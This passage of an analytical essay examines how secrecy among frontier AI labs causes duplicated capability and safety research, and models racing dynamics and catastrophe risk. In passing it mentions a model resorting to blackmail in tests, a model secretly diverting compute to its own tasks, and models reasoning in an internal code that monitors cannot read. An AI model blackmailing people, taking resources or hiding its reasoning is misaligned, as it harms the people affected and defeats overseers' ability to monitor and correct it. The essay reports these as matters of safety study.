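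When the public project sequenced these genes, it duplicated Celera's work but made the data freely available to everyone. Something similar happens when an open-weight developer works out a closed lab's method and publishes it. Two labs have then done the same search, but the next lab doesn't have to repeat it.

Full secrecy could do more damage than Celera's terms, since a lab can't build on a method it has never seen. But an AI lab that rediscovers a rival's trade secret can usually use it without a licence, whereas companies that wanted to use Celera's genes had to negotiate one or wait. Williams's estimate is therefore stronger evidence that temporary restrictions can have lasting effects than of how large those effects would be in AI.

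### Failures that rivals could see

Drug trials show how companies react to news of their rivals' failures, the kind of information AI labs share least. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) tracked drugs in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger examined whether companies became more likely to drop a project after a competitor dropped a similar one.

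Companies abandoned their own projects at a 23% higher rate after news that a drug using the same technology had failed. The rate more than doubled if the failed drug was also for the same disease. When a rival's drug for the same disease failed but used a different technology, companies on average didn't change course. They seem to have been learning about the science rather than just reacting to having one fewer competitor.

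Krieger estimated that this learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending, and that without it companies would have run 3.7% more quarters of phase II trials. That saving is much smaller than the roughly one-quarter of time and money that full sharing saved in Akcigit and Liu's simulation. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Krieger covers one stage of testing and only the effect of news about failures. Even so, the small real-world saving is another reason to doubt that hidden dead ends account for most of the cost of research.

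AI labs might gain more than drug companies from hearing about rivals' failures, because they currently see so few of them. However, phase II trials are slow and expensive, so a drug company can learn of a rival's failure early enough to save much of the money it would have spent. Many AI experiments finish within days, and a lab may have run its own test before it hears about anyone else's. News of failures would probably help AI labs most with large experiments that take months to set up.

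### Leaders, followers and the whole industry

Secrecy can slow most labs, and so lower the industry's average pace, without much slowing the lab with the most capable model. People worried about dangerous new abilities will probably care most about that leading lab's pace. Customers may care more about the other labs, which make new abilities cheaper and more widely available.

In the earlier example with two labs and ten candidate methods, sharing results cuts the time to the first discovery from 3.85 months to 3.0, which makes the leader 28% faster. The average lab becomes 83% faster, making its own discovery in 3.0 months instead of 5.5, because the losing lab no longer has to keep searching.

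The difference grows when labs are unequal. Suppose one lab does ten units of research a year and two smaller labs do one each, with λ still at 0.5. The table shows how much full sharing would speed up their discovery of methods if none changed its spending.

| | Nothing leaked before | Half leaked before |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 10% | 4% |
| Each small lab | 246% | 36% |
| Average of the three | 101% | 23% |

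The large lab gains little because it already does most of the research. Its real gain might be even smaller, since it can already read the papers that many smaller labs publish. The small labs gain a great deal, but they would still have fewer chips for training, so their models might not improve as much as their methods. Epoch AI adds that copying mainly helps labs catch up. To overtake the leader, a lab needs its own innovations, although catching up makes that easier.

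Which example is closer to reality depends on which labs are keeping secrets from each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar enough resources that secrecy among them could noticeably slow frontier progress, as in the example with three equal labs. Secrecy between those companies and much smaller Chinese labs would mostly slow the Chinese labs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including the transformer, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with size) and reasoning models. If that pattern continues, secrecy among the largest labs will affect frontier progress more than secrecy between them and everyone else.

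### When compute matters more than ideas

Labs improve their models by training them with more compute as well as by finding better methods, and Epoch AI thinks compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. If half of all progress came from methods and half from extra compute, a 22% faster pace of discovery would speed up overall progress by 11%, and the large lab's 4% would shrink to 2%.

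Sharing can be just as useful when compute is scarce, though. A lab with more promising ideas than chips to test them gains much more from a result that lets it skip a test than from another idea. A rumour from a rival that a method works may leave the lab with nearly as many experiments to run, whereas full measurements at several model sizes could free up chips for something new.

A lab can also have trouble using all its resources at once. In an article on parallel research, Epoch AI suggests that progress is limited by research input or by the ability to divide and coordinate the work, whichever is scarcer. It thinks input has usually been the tighter limit, but that this could change if AI systems automate research and the supply of researchers grows very quickly. A thousand AI agents might then repeat each other's experiments inside a single company. A company that couldn't organise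 its own findings would benefit less from another lab's.

### Whether secrecy makes research more varied

Labs that can't see each other's work may try more approaches. Suppose three labs each have a 30% chance of a breakthrough this year, using different methods whose chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. If open publication led all three to use the same method, so that they all succeeded or all failed, the chance would be 30%. Secrecy would then more than double the chance of a breakthrough this year, though the labs that failed would still have to find the successful method for themselves.

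The evidence gives this argument only limited support. After American patent applications became public sooner, similarity fell between close competitors' inventions and rose between more distant ones. Williams also cites a study that found exclusive rights to genetically engineered mice reduced the variety of experiments. In Krieger's data, companies seemed more willing to attempt risky projects when more competitors were using the same technology, perhaps because they expected to learn from each other's results.

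Patents may explain part of the first finding, because a company gains little from copying an invention it can't legally sell. AI labs face fewer patent barriers, so open publication could lead them to use the same methods. But the frontier labs have kept their methods secret for several years and, as far as outsiders can tell, still build broadly similar models. They hire from the same pool of researchers and test their models on many of the same benchmarks, which may limit variety more than publication would.

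### The reward for finding a method first

Secrecy also raises the reward for a discovery. This attracts more spending, which speeds up progress in the patent race models even when it is wasteful. In 1998, for example, after Celera announced its plans to sequence the genome, the public project moved its target for finishing from 2005 to 2003, and many observers attributed the change to the competition. The prospect of exclusive data may have sped up the sequencing, while the restrictions on that data slowed the work that followed. Williams didn't estimate which effect was larger.

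Jones and Williams compared these forces across the American economy. In one typical calibration, with λ at 0.5, the best level of research spending for society was about 1.7 times the actual level. If companies took account of the duplication they caused, they would do half as much research, but if they could collect the full value of their inventions, they would do 140% more. Their model doesn't include the risk that an invention harms people, so it can't show whether faster AI progress would be good. But it suggests that weakening the reward for research could slow progress more than reducing duplication would speed it up.

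In the earlier example of three equal AI labs with half of their research already leaking, full sharing would make them no faster than secrecy if each lab cut its research by a third. If nothing had been leaking, the cut would have to be two-thirds. But in the example with one large lab and half of all research leaking, a cut of only 8% at every lab would cancel the large lab's entire gain. These thresholds do not depend on λ.

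In Gan's model, labs slow down considerably if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can get ahead. Real labs would still compete through their chips, products and customers, so they might cut their research less. But if the leader has far more compute than its rivals, even a small cut would make its progress slower than under secrecy. In the same example, its followers could cut their research by up to 46% and still improve their methods faster than under secrecy.

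## What duplication does to safety work

People who think duplicated research harms safety make two claims. One is that labs repeat each other's capability research with chips, staff and time that they could use for safety research. The other is that labs also keep safety research secret, so their safety teams repeat each other's work and some models lack protections that a rival has already developed. Safety research here means work on making AI systems behave as intended, detecting dangerous abilities and preventing misuse.

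### Where freed resources would go

A lab that stopped repeating its rivals' experiments would free up compute, but it would not have to use that compute for safety research. Suppose the lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research, and the rest into serving customers and other uses. If it split the freed compute between capability and safety research in the same ten-to-one ratio, safety would get about 9% of it. If customers and other uses also took their usual shares, safety would get 5%.

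Safety research could fall further behind capability research even if it received about $9 of every $100 saved. Suppose a fifth of the lab's capability research repeats what rivals already know, while none of its safety research does. The lab then spends 40% of its compute on new capability research and 5% on safety, a ratio of eight to one. If rivals shared their capability results and the lab split the savings this way, its safety research would grow by 18% and its new capability research by 23%. To keep the ratio at eight to one, the lab would have to give safety about $11 of every $100 saved.

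A lab's current budget may be a poor guide to how it would spend money saved by sharing research. Some labs may feel they need a certain amount of capability research to keep up with rivals, and fund safety from whatever is left. For these labs, sharing could free a lot of money for safety. But their rivals would save money too, and if they spent it on capabilities, keeping up would become more expensive.

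Labs could also get compute for safety research by serving customers less. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how late new capabilities can arrive. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the risk at each level of capability. In the main scenario, taking chips from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the baseline risk is lower. Taking chips from capability research as well reduces it by at most one more percentage point.

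Gan chose the 75% and 25% figures to test the model, so they aren't forecasts. They still suggest that a lab can spend much more on safety without waiting for rivals to share their methods.

A reliable shift towards safety would probably need a rule about how companies allocate compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and disclose how they use their chips, so that outsiders can check whether they have moved compute away from capabilities. In their example, capability research drops from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Serving customers takes 51%, which leaves 29% for everything else, including safety.

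### How much labs spend on safety now

Anthropic has published one of the few direct figures on safety's share of research compute. In September 2026, it estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If Anthropic divided freed research compute in the same way, safety would get a little over $40 million of the $0.7 billion of duplicated compute in the earlier example of Anthropic and OpenAI.

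The figure covers a single week, and a share of compute probably understates the effort that goes into safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development") reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. A team studying a finished model might have many researchers but few chips. Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated to slow down.

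Running safety systems also costs money, separately from research. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute use (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A lab can therefore spend heavily on safety without learning anything that a rival could reuse. The 20% figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's percentage for safety research, because it measures the extra compute used for monitoring.

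Staff numbers are just as hard to compare. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there were building safety systems. He said most worked on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, and fewer on the risk that AI systems might seek power. A count that included only the people working on power-seeking would be much smaller than one that included both groups.

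Publications are an even weaker guide. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to judge whether 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were about safety, based on their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that the count missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research. They also noted that labs publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so safety can look like a much bigger part of a lab's research than it is.

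### Safety research that stays inside the labs

Current and former staff agree that labs leave some safety research unpublished, but disagree about how much and why. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) collects their accounts and expresses confidence that the practice exists, but much less confidence about the reasons.

The accounts from OpenAI are the most mixed. French-Owen said most of its safety work was unpublished and the company should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI had published most of its research relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe). The two may be describing different work, since French-Owen was mainly talking about practical safety systems. Gao also said other staff might feel more pressure not to publish. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to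 existential risk. A former policy researcher said getting papers approved had become harder over the years, especially those that described a problem without offering a solution.

A former member of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, said the team had mostly been free to publish. They added that breakthroughs tended to spread informally anyway. Informal sharing could help labs in the same city, but probably not a lab in China.

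A senior Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on "strategic" papers may have delayed some safety research too.

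These are the recollections of a few people, several of them anonymous, and some describe labs as they were years ago. None shows that two safety teams ran the same experiment. But if safety teams at several labs work on similar problems and leave results unpublished, some repetition seems very likely.

### Motives for withholding safety research

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests several ways a lab could benefit from keeping a safety result secret. It could advertise itself as the only safe choice, or use the result to make its models more reliable than a rival's. If governments later tightened the rules, it could comply sooner than its competitors. It might also wait to publish until the public cared more about safety and would give it more credit.

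Some results could embarrass the lab that found them. If a lab published a protective technique that it considered too expensive to use, critics could ask why it wasn't using it. Publishing an unsolved problem can also bring bad press. One reader of the essay recalled that when Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news articles attacked Claude, although Anthropic had chosen to publish research that other labs could have done. Another reader thought the criticism was fair because Anthropic had seemed to present some of Claude's drastic behaviour as intentional. The essay's author replied that Anthropic's report had called such behaviour concerning.

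Labs probably have a stronger commercial motive to prevent everyday failures than catastrophes. A business will pay more for a model that doesn't leak customer data or invent company policies. One reader argued that the same business has little reason to pay more for a model that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction, because everyone else would share the benefit. A customer who did care about everyone would want the lab to publish the research. The essay's author replied that the two kinds of failure overlap. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks would be expensive for a customer and could also be a sign of more serious danger.

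The author thinks more innocent explanations probably account for most of the unpublished research. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and staff under pressure to release a model may have no time for it. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that don't seem worth a paper, even though together they might save another lab months. Labs may also hold back early findings that could cause a false alarm.

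The reason a lab hasn't published its safety work makes little difference to a rival that has to repeat it, but it affects the remedy. If researchers lack time to write papers, labs could publish short, informal notes. Those would do little about a result that executives have decided to hide.

### Why competing labs may fund too little safety research

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competing labs probably underfund exploratory safety research, which looks for new approaches rather than improving existing ones. A lab pays for the whole search in advance without knowing whether it will succeed, and if it does, much of the benefit spills over to the lab's rivals.

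For example, suppose a new safety technique costs $30 million to develop and would save each of four labs $10 million in accident costs. Together the labs would gain $40 million, so the research is worth doing, but no single lab would pay for it. Keeping the result secret wouldn't change this, because the lab that developed it would still gain only $10 million.

If the technique were worth $35 million to each lab, each would be willing to develop it alone for $30 million. Under secrecy, the four labs could then spend $120 million on work they could have done once and shared. If they had to publish, each might wait for another to pay. Sharing the cost would solve both problems, but the labs would still ignore the benefits to people outside the industry, who could suffer most of the harm from a serious accident.

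Competition encourages some safety research. Trout points out that a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so labs have good reason to work on the problem. They have less reason to work on making rare catastrophes less likely, because that work brings in few customers and a start-up may worry more about running out of money. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Trout cites, 70% thought the field should give safety research more priority. When the question's examples included biased decisions by AI systems, about as many wanted safety to get more priority, but fewer wanted it to get much more. Trout takes this as a sign that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected.

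Nobody has measured the shortfall. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, partly because an insurer covering several labs could pay for research that all of them would use. But the general argument doesn't depend on that proposal, and economists have long used the same reasoning to justify public grants for basic science.

### Crash data from self-driving cars

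Self-driving car companies are a well-documented case of competitors keeping safety knowledge private. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2023 interviews with 12 people, each from a different organisation, who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. All saw benefits in sharing the records, but most were unwilling to make their own public.

The interviewees described a lot of repeated work. Companies sent test cars down the same streets to collect similar data, and none of the 12 used outside safety-critical data to design their vehicles. One interviewee in the San Francisco Bay Area said it was "crazy how many autonomous cars drive around" collecting the same thing. Finding the dangerous moments in the footage was also expensive, and one company employed 600 to 700 people to label its data.

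Sandhaus and colleagues found that the usual explanations, such as privacy and the difficulty of storing so much data, were obstacles that companies could overcome and sometimes used as excuses. The companies already blurred faces, for example. They were more worried about what the records would reveal:

- **How the company defines danger:** The situations it chooses to record show what it considers a hazard.
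- **How it builds its software:** The format and labels can give away the design of its sensors and AI models, including unreleased ones.
- **Where its cars fail:** A collection of difficult cases is partly a list of weaknesses.
- **Who might be liable:** Some records show drivers looking at their phones or breaking the law.

AI labs could have similar worries. A report on how a model got around its safeguards might reveal how the lab trains the model, what tools it has and which attacks still work. One proposal from the study is for car companies to contribute dangerous scenarios to a shared simulator without sharing the recordings they came from. A rival could then test its car against a hazard without learning how another company's software handled it. AI labs could exchange safety tests in a similar way.

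The study is limited because its interviewees came through the researchers' personal contacts, mainly represented Western companies, and may have been more open than their colleagues. Safety is also a larger part of what a self-driving car company sells than of what an AI lab sells. The interviews are therefore better evidence about failures that customers notice than about rare catastrophes.

Competition doesn't always lead to secrecy about safety. Sandhaus and colleagues mention that Volvo let other manufacturers freely use Nils Bohlin's seat belt design, which has reportedly saved millions of lives. But the seat belt was a finished device, and sharing it revealed little about how Volvo would design its next car.

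### When separate safety teams are useful

Some duplicated safety research may be worthwhile. *On closed-door AI safety research* notes that a team that develops a technique itself is likely to understand it better and build it into products more carefully. Two labs that test the same idea on different models can also learn whether it works generally, but only if they compare results. If they don't, one lab may release a model with a protection that failed in the other's trials.

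Outside researchers can provide some of this checking in public. When they repeat a lab's secret work and publish the results, every other lab can use them. But outside researchers have to guess what the labs are doing, and they may neglect an obvious problem because they wrongly assume a lab is working on it.

Repeating safety work could also slow capabilities, because a lab that can't copy a rival's safety techniques has to use its own researchers and chips to develop them. Some people would welcome that, but the effect is probably small. If a lab spent 6% of its research compute on safety and the rest on capabilities, doubling the safety share would reduce capability research by about 6%. With the exponent λ at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, that would slow its discoveries by about 3%. The slowdown would also happen only if customers or regulators insisted on the protection, since otherwise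 the lab could do without it.

A stronger reason to withhold some safety results is that they also help labs build more capable models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began as a way to make models follow human wishes. It also helped turn language models into popular chatbots, and revenue from those chatbots funded more capability research. One reader of the essay suggested that the same may be true of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check unaided. The reader believed that scalable oversight makes up a large part of the labs' safety research.

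Publishing a result of this kind could make rival models both safer and more capable. Whether that reduces the overall danger depends on which effect is larger, and on whether labs respond to safer methods by moving faster. A lab that withholds the result out of caution can still use the capability gain itself, so it may also benefit commercially.

Publishing safety research could help attackers, and some researchers worry that future models will learn bad behaviour from papers describing it, although labs could filter those papers out of their training data. Neither concern justifies hiding a defence that would help other labs but not attackers. The labs' agreement to exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum doesn't appear to cover such defences.

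### What outside reviewers can see and publish

Secrecy about methods also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a model is safe. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a person familiar with past reviews who said that information about a model's risks can overlap with what labs consider crucial trade secrets, which leads to arguments and deletions. For instance, a reviewer who wants to know whether a model can hide its reasoning may need to know how the lab built and trained it, and those details could save a rival months of work.

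Anthropic and OpenAI both promised reviewers independence in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters that the companies were still seeking strict control over publication until at least 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by firms new to the work while they learn how its models operate. According to Stan, OpenAI said reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts.

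Readers of that disclosure would know that something was missing but not how much it mattered. The companies also choose their own reviewers, who may hesitate to complain publicly about a client. But labs have a legitimate reason to check drafts, since a careless report could reveal a valuable method or an unfixed security flaw.

Measures to protect secrets could also create duplication. Under the proposed ban on reviewers working inside two labs at once, a team that discovered a dangerous training practice at one lab couldn't immediately look for it at another. Each lab would need separate reviewers, who might spend months learning the same lessons.

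Ajeya Cotra encountered related problems while working on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in May 2026. The report assessed the risk that people might lose control of AI systems at frontier companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. Cotra writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that METR had to justify each question in advance by showing a clear connection to that risk.

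METR could therefore ask about dangers it already had in mind. It asked whether any company had built models that reason in an internal code instead of English, which would make their reasoning harder to monitor, and all four said they hadn't. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process in detail. If the process contained a danger that nobody outside the company had thought of, METR was unlikely to find it through the questionnaire.

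Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them, and the companies could then remove information from the published report. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more people, Cotra writes, these people raised many considerations that it had missed. By then, much of the analysis was done, in a field that Cotra says even the experts understand little.

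## How a private lead rewards speed

A lab that keeps its methods secret can use its lead to attract customers, investors and staff, so it gains from making a discovery early as well as from making it at all. If every finding reached every lab at once, labs would lose much of this reason to hurry. The classic patent-race models explain why a prize for coming first leads firms to overspend. Unlike those models, the one Gan published in November 2026 accounts for the possibility that a fast race endangers everyone, including the winner.

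### A prize and a shared danger

Gan imagines three equal labs going through what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research, uses 5% for safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that devotes 50% to capability research takes 18 months to reach the end of the period.

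Each of the three labs adds to the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. The hazard comes partly from using capable models and partly from training stronger ones that nobody yet understands, and safety research reduces both. With Gan's numbers, the total risk is 75% if every lab spends half its compute on capability research, and slowing down reduces it because the extra time for safety research outweighs the longer exposure at each level of capability.

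If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a company worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, and Gan sets κ (kappa) at 0.075. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of the prize instead of one in three. By the same formula, a lead of four to seven months, about as long as rivals have recently taken to match an advance, would raise its chance to 40–46%.

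### When a lab accepts another month of delay

The condition for slowing down uses five quantities:

- **N** is the number of labs, here 3.
- **r** is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%.
- **κ** is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early.
- **π** is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end, Π / (Π + NB). Gan sets it at one half, so the prize is worth three times B.
- **V** is the hazard that disappears if every lab arrives a month later. (In the patent-race formulas above, V was the value of the prize.) It is large when labs are moving fast and small when they have already slowed down.

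Suppose one lab considers arriving a month later while its rivals carry on as before. Because it controls only one of the N research programmes, total hazard falls by V/N. The lab loses a proportion r of its payoff by waiting. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. When the labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces that chance by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by Π, and dividing by the Π/N + B that the lab expects to own, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if

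V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, after multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. Total hazard falls by the full V, no lab's odds of winning change, and the only downside is the wait. The labs as a group therefore accept another month of delay whenever V ≥ r.

With Gan's numbers, a month's delay is worthwhile to a racing lab only if it removes at least 8.3% of the hazard, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the racing lab's threshold, each lab's neglect of the danger to its rivals for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5.

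At the racing pace, V is also 8.3%, so a lab has nothing to gain by moving a little faster or slower. If one lab delayed by a month, everyone's chance of survival would rise from 25% to about 25.7%, which would increase the lab's expected payoff by 2.75%. But a 2.5% loss from worse odds of winning and a 0.25% loss from waiting would cancel that gain. If all three labs delayed together, the chance of survival would rise to about 27%, and each would lose only the 0.25% from waiting.

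### Racing compared with a common rule

The table gives Gan's main results, plus one duration (37 months) that follows from the model's equation for progress.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, each counting all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs, with a lottery for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
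| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops capability research at first. But compute keeps doubling for nearly six years, and by the end 0.06% of that compute is more than three times what each racing lab used for research at the start. The 69 months therefore depend on labs continuing to buy chips at today's pace while hardly using them to build stronger models.

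The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which cause of racing is removed first. If the contest went first, with a lottery deciding the prize so that speed no longer helped, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 63 points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first had to account for all the hazard its own work adds, ending the contest afterward would close only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

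The answers differ so much because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates behaves as if every private benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. With either cause alone, labs would spend only a few percent of their compute on capability research.

### More labs, and more safety work

In the main version of Gan's model, adding a lab makes each of the others race harder. The hazard reduction that a lab requires before accepting a month's delay rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. This is because each lab has one more rival to take the prize from and is responsible for a smaller part of the total hazard. The second reason assumes that the labs share a fixed total. If each new lab instead adds its own full amount of hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, although total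 risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan gives each new lab its own compute, whereas this model splits a fixed amount among more firms. Each firm then devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk rises.

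They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because some of the resources go to safety. Sharing methods would also free up resources, so by the same reasoning it might make a race between two or three labs safer and a crowded race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors did not test the effect of sharing methods.

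The two models differ on how much one cautious lab can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if one company could convincingly commit to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down too, which could leave all of them better off. In Gan's calculation, if one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this drop is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller relative to B, the rivals would speed up in response to a slight slowdown by one lab.

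Better safety research also makes the labs in Gan's model race faster, because moving fast becomes less dangerous. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the reduction in risk.

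Requiring labs to spend more on safety has a similar effect. If racing labs each had to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would then be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it could reduce risk without slowing the race.

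### If labs published everything at once

In Gan's Proposition 3, every lab publishes every capability finding immediately, so all of them build on the same knowledge. A lab that works faster then speeds up its rivals as much as itself. Its chance of winning stays at one in three, so the contest no longer rewards speed.

Publication also makes each lab take account of the whole danger. When three labs share one body of knowledge, extra work by one lab moves the common arrival date a third as far, and adds a third as much hazard, as the same extra work by all three. Because both effects shrink by the same factor, a lab accepts another month of delay whenever V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule. The labs slow to an average research share of 0.06% without being ordered to.

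Gan names three ways in which real publication would fall short, one of which is delay. If labs published their findings three months late, the discoverer's lead would improve its odds against each rival by 25%. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that even a freely available idea takes time and effort to copy, so its originator keeps a brief advantage. Some of the contest would therefore remain even if labs published on the day of discovery.

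A lab could also use everything its rivals published while keeping its own best results private. At the slow pace of the common rule, a secret one-month head start would raise the lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, while the added danger would lower it by less than 0.1%. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that the longer a lab's internal capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly.

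Labs may choose not to publish. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models labs that care only about their position relative to their best rival. In the model, a lab opens its work if outside contributions help it more than the release helps that rival. Labs far behind are more likely to meet this condition, because the leaders have little to learn from them. The leading labs, whose secrecy matters most to the race, are therefore the least likely to give it up voluntarily.

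The third limit is that foreign rivals can read the findings too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models a foreign programme six months behind the leader that gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to copy as the gap closed. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These figures describe a scenario, and nobody has measured the 81%. But publication would give a follower more to copy, and a government that feared losing its lead might press its own labs to speed up again.

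Gan also leaves out the time labs would save by no longer repeating each other's work, because shared knowledge in the model grows with the average of the labs' research, not the total. If the three labs divided the work perfectly and didn't cut their research, the takeoff would shrink to the 12.5 months calculated earlier for a threefold increase in research. With complete publication, the takeoff could therefore last anywhere from 12.5 to 69 months, depending on how much the labs cut their research in response.

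Bostrom is more pessimistic about openness, because a leader can't pause without losing its place if several developers have the same methods. Suppose a safety system takes six months to build and test once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead could not. If enough competitors are close behind, at least one might skip the safety system.

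Gan's labs don't have this problem under full publication because they are all equal and all prefer the slow pace. Bostrom's argument is stronger if some developers think the danger is small or care less about it. Secrecy might then give a careful leader time for safety work, but only if the leader chose to use it that way. In Gan's contest, a lead only slightly reduces the temptation to hurry. A lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would still gain about 2.1% from better odds for each extra month, compared with 2.5% for a lab with no lead.

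### How much the figures depend on assumptions

Gan's model assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and Gan chose the value of κ that would make them do so, without observing how strongly real labs respond to the prize. The 8.3% is therefore not evidence that a contest drives real labs. It does show that discounting and neglect of rivals' losses, which together come to 0.75% a month, could not explain such a fast race if the labs believed it carried a 75% chance of catastrophe.

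The contest matters less when the risk is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing lab accepts another month of delay when that month removes at least 1.7% of the hazard. This threshold is about seven times the common rule's, instead of 33 times. Ending the contest closes 69% of the gap in risk if this change is made first and 20% if it is made second, for an average of 44%.

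If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 to 10%, though those estimates didn't assume a full-speed takeoff. A lab whose leaders put the risk that low may hurry because it wants the benefits sooner, and making its rivals' methods public would give it little reason to slow down.

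The model also leaves out what labs earn during the race. In its four-lab case, each lab spends 95% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and none on serving customers. Real labs need revenue from customers to pay for chips and reassure investors, and serving those customers should leave less compute for research. But better models bring in more revenue, which gives labs another reason to improve them quickly.

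Even the common rule considers only the labs' own losses. A rule that also counted everyone else's would probably be stricter.

### Leaks that shorten a lead

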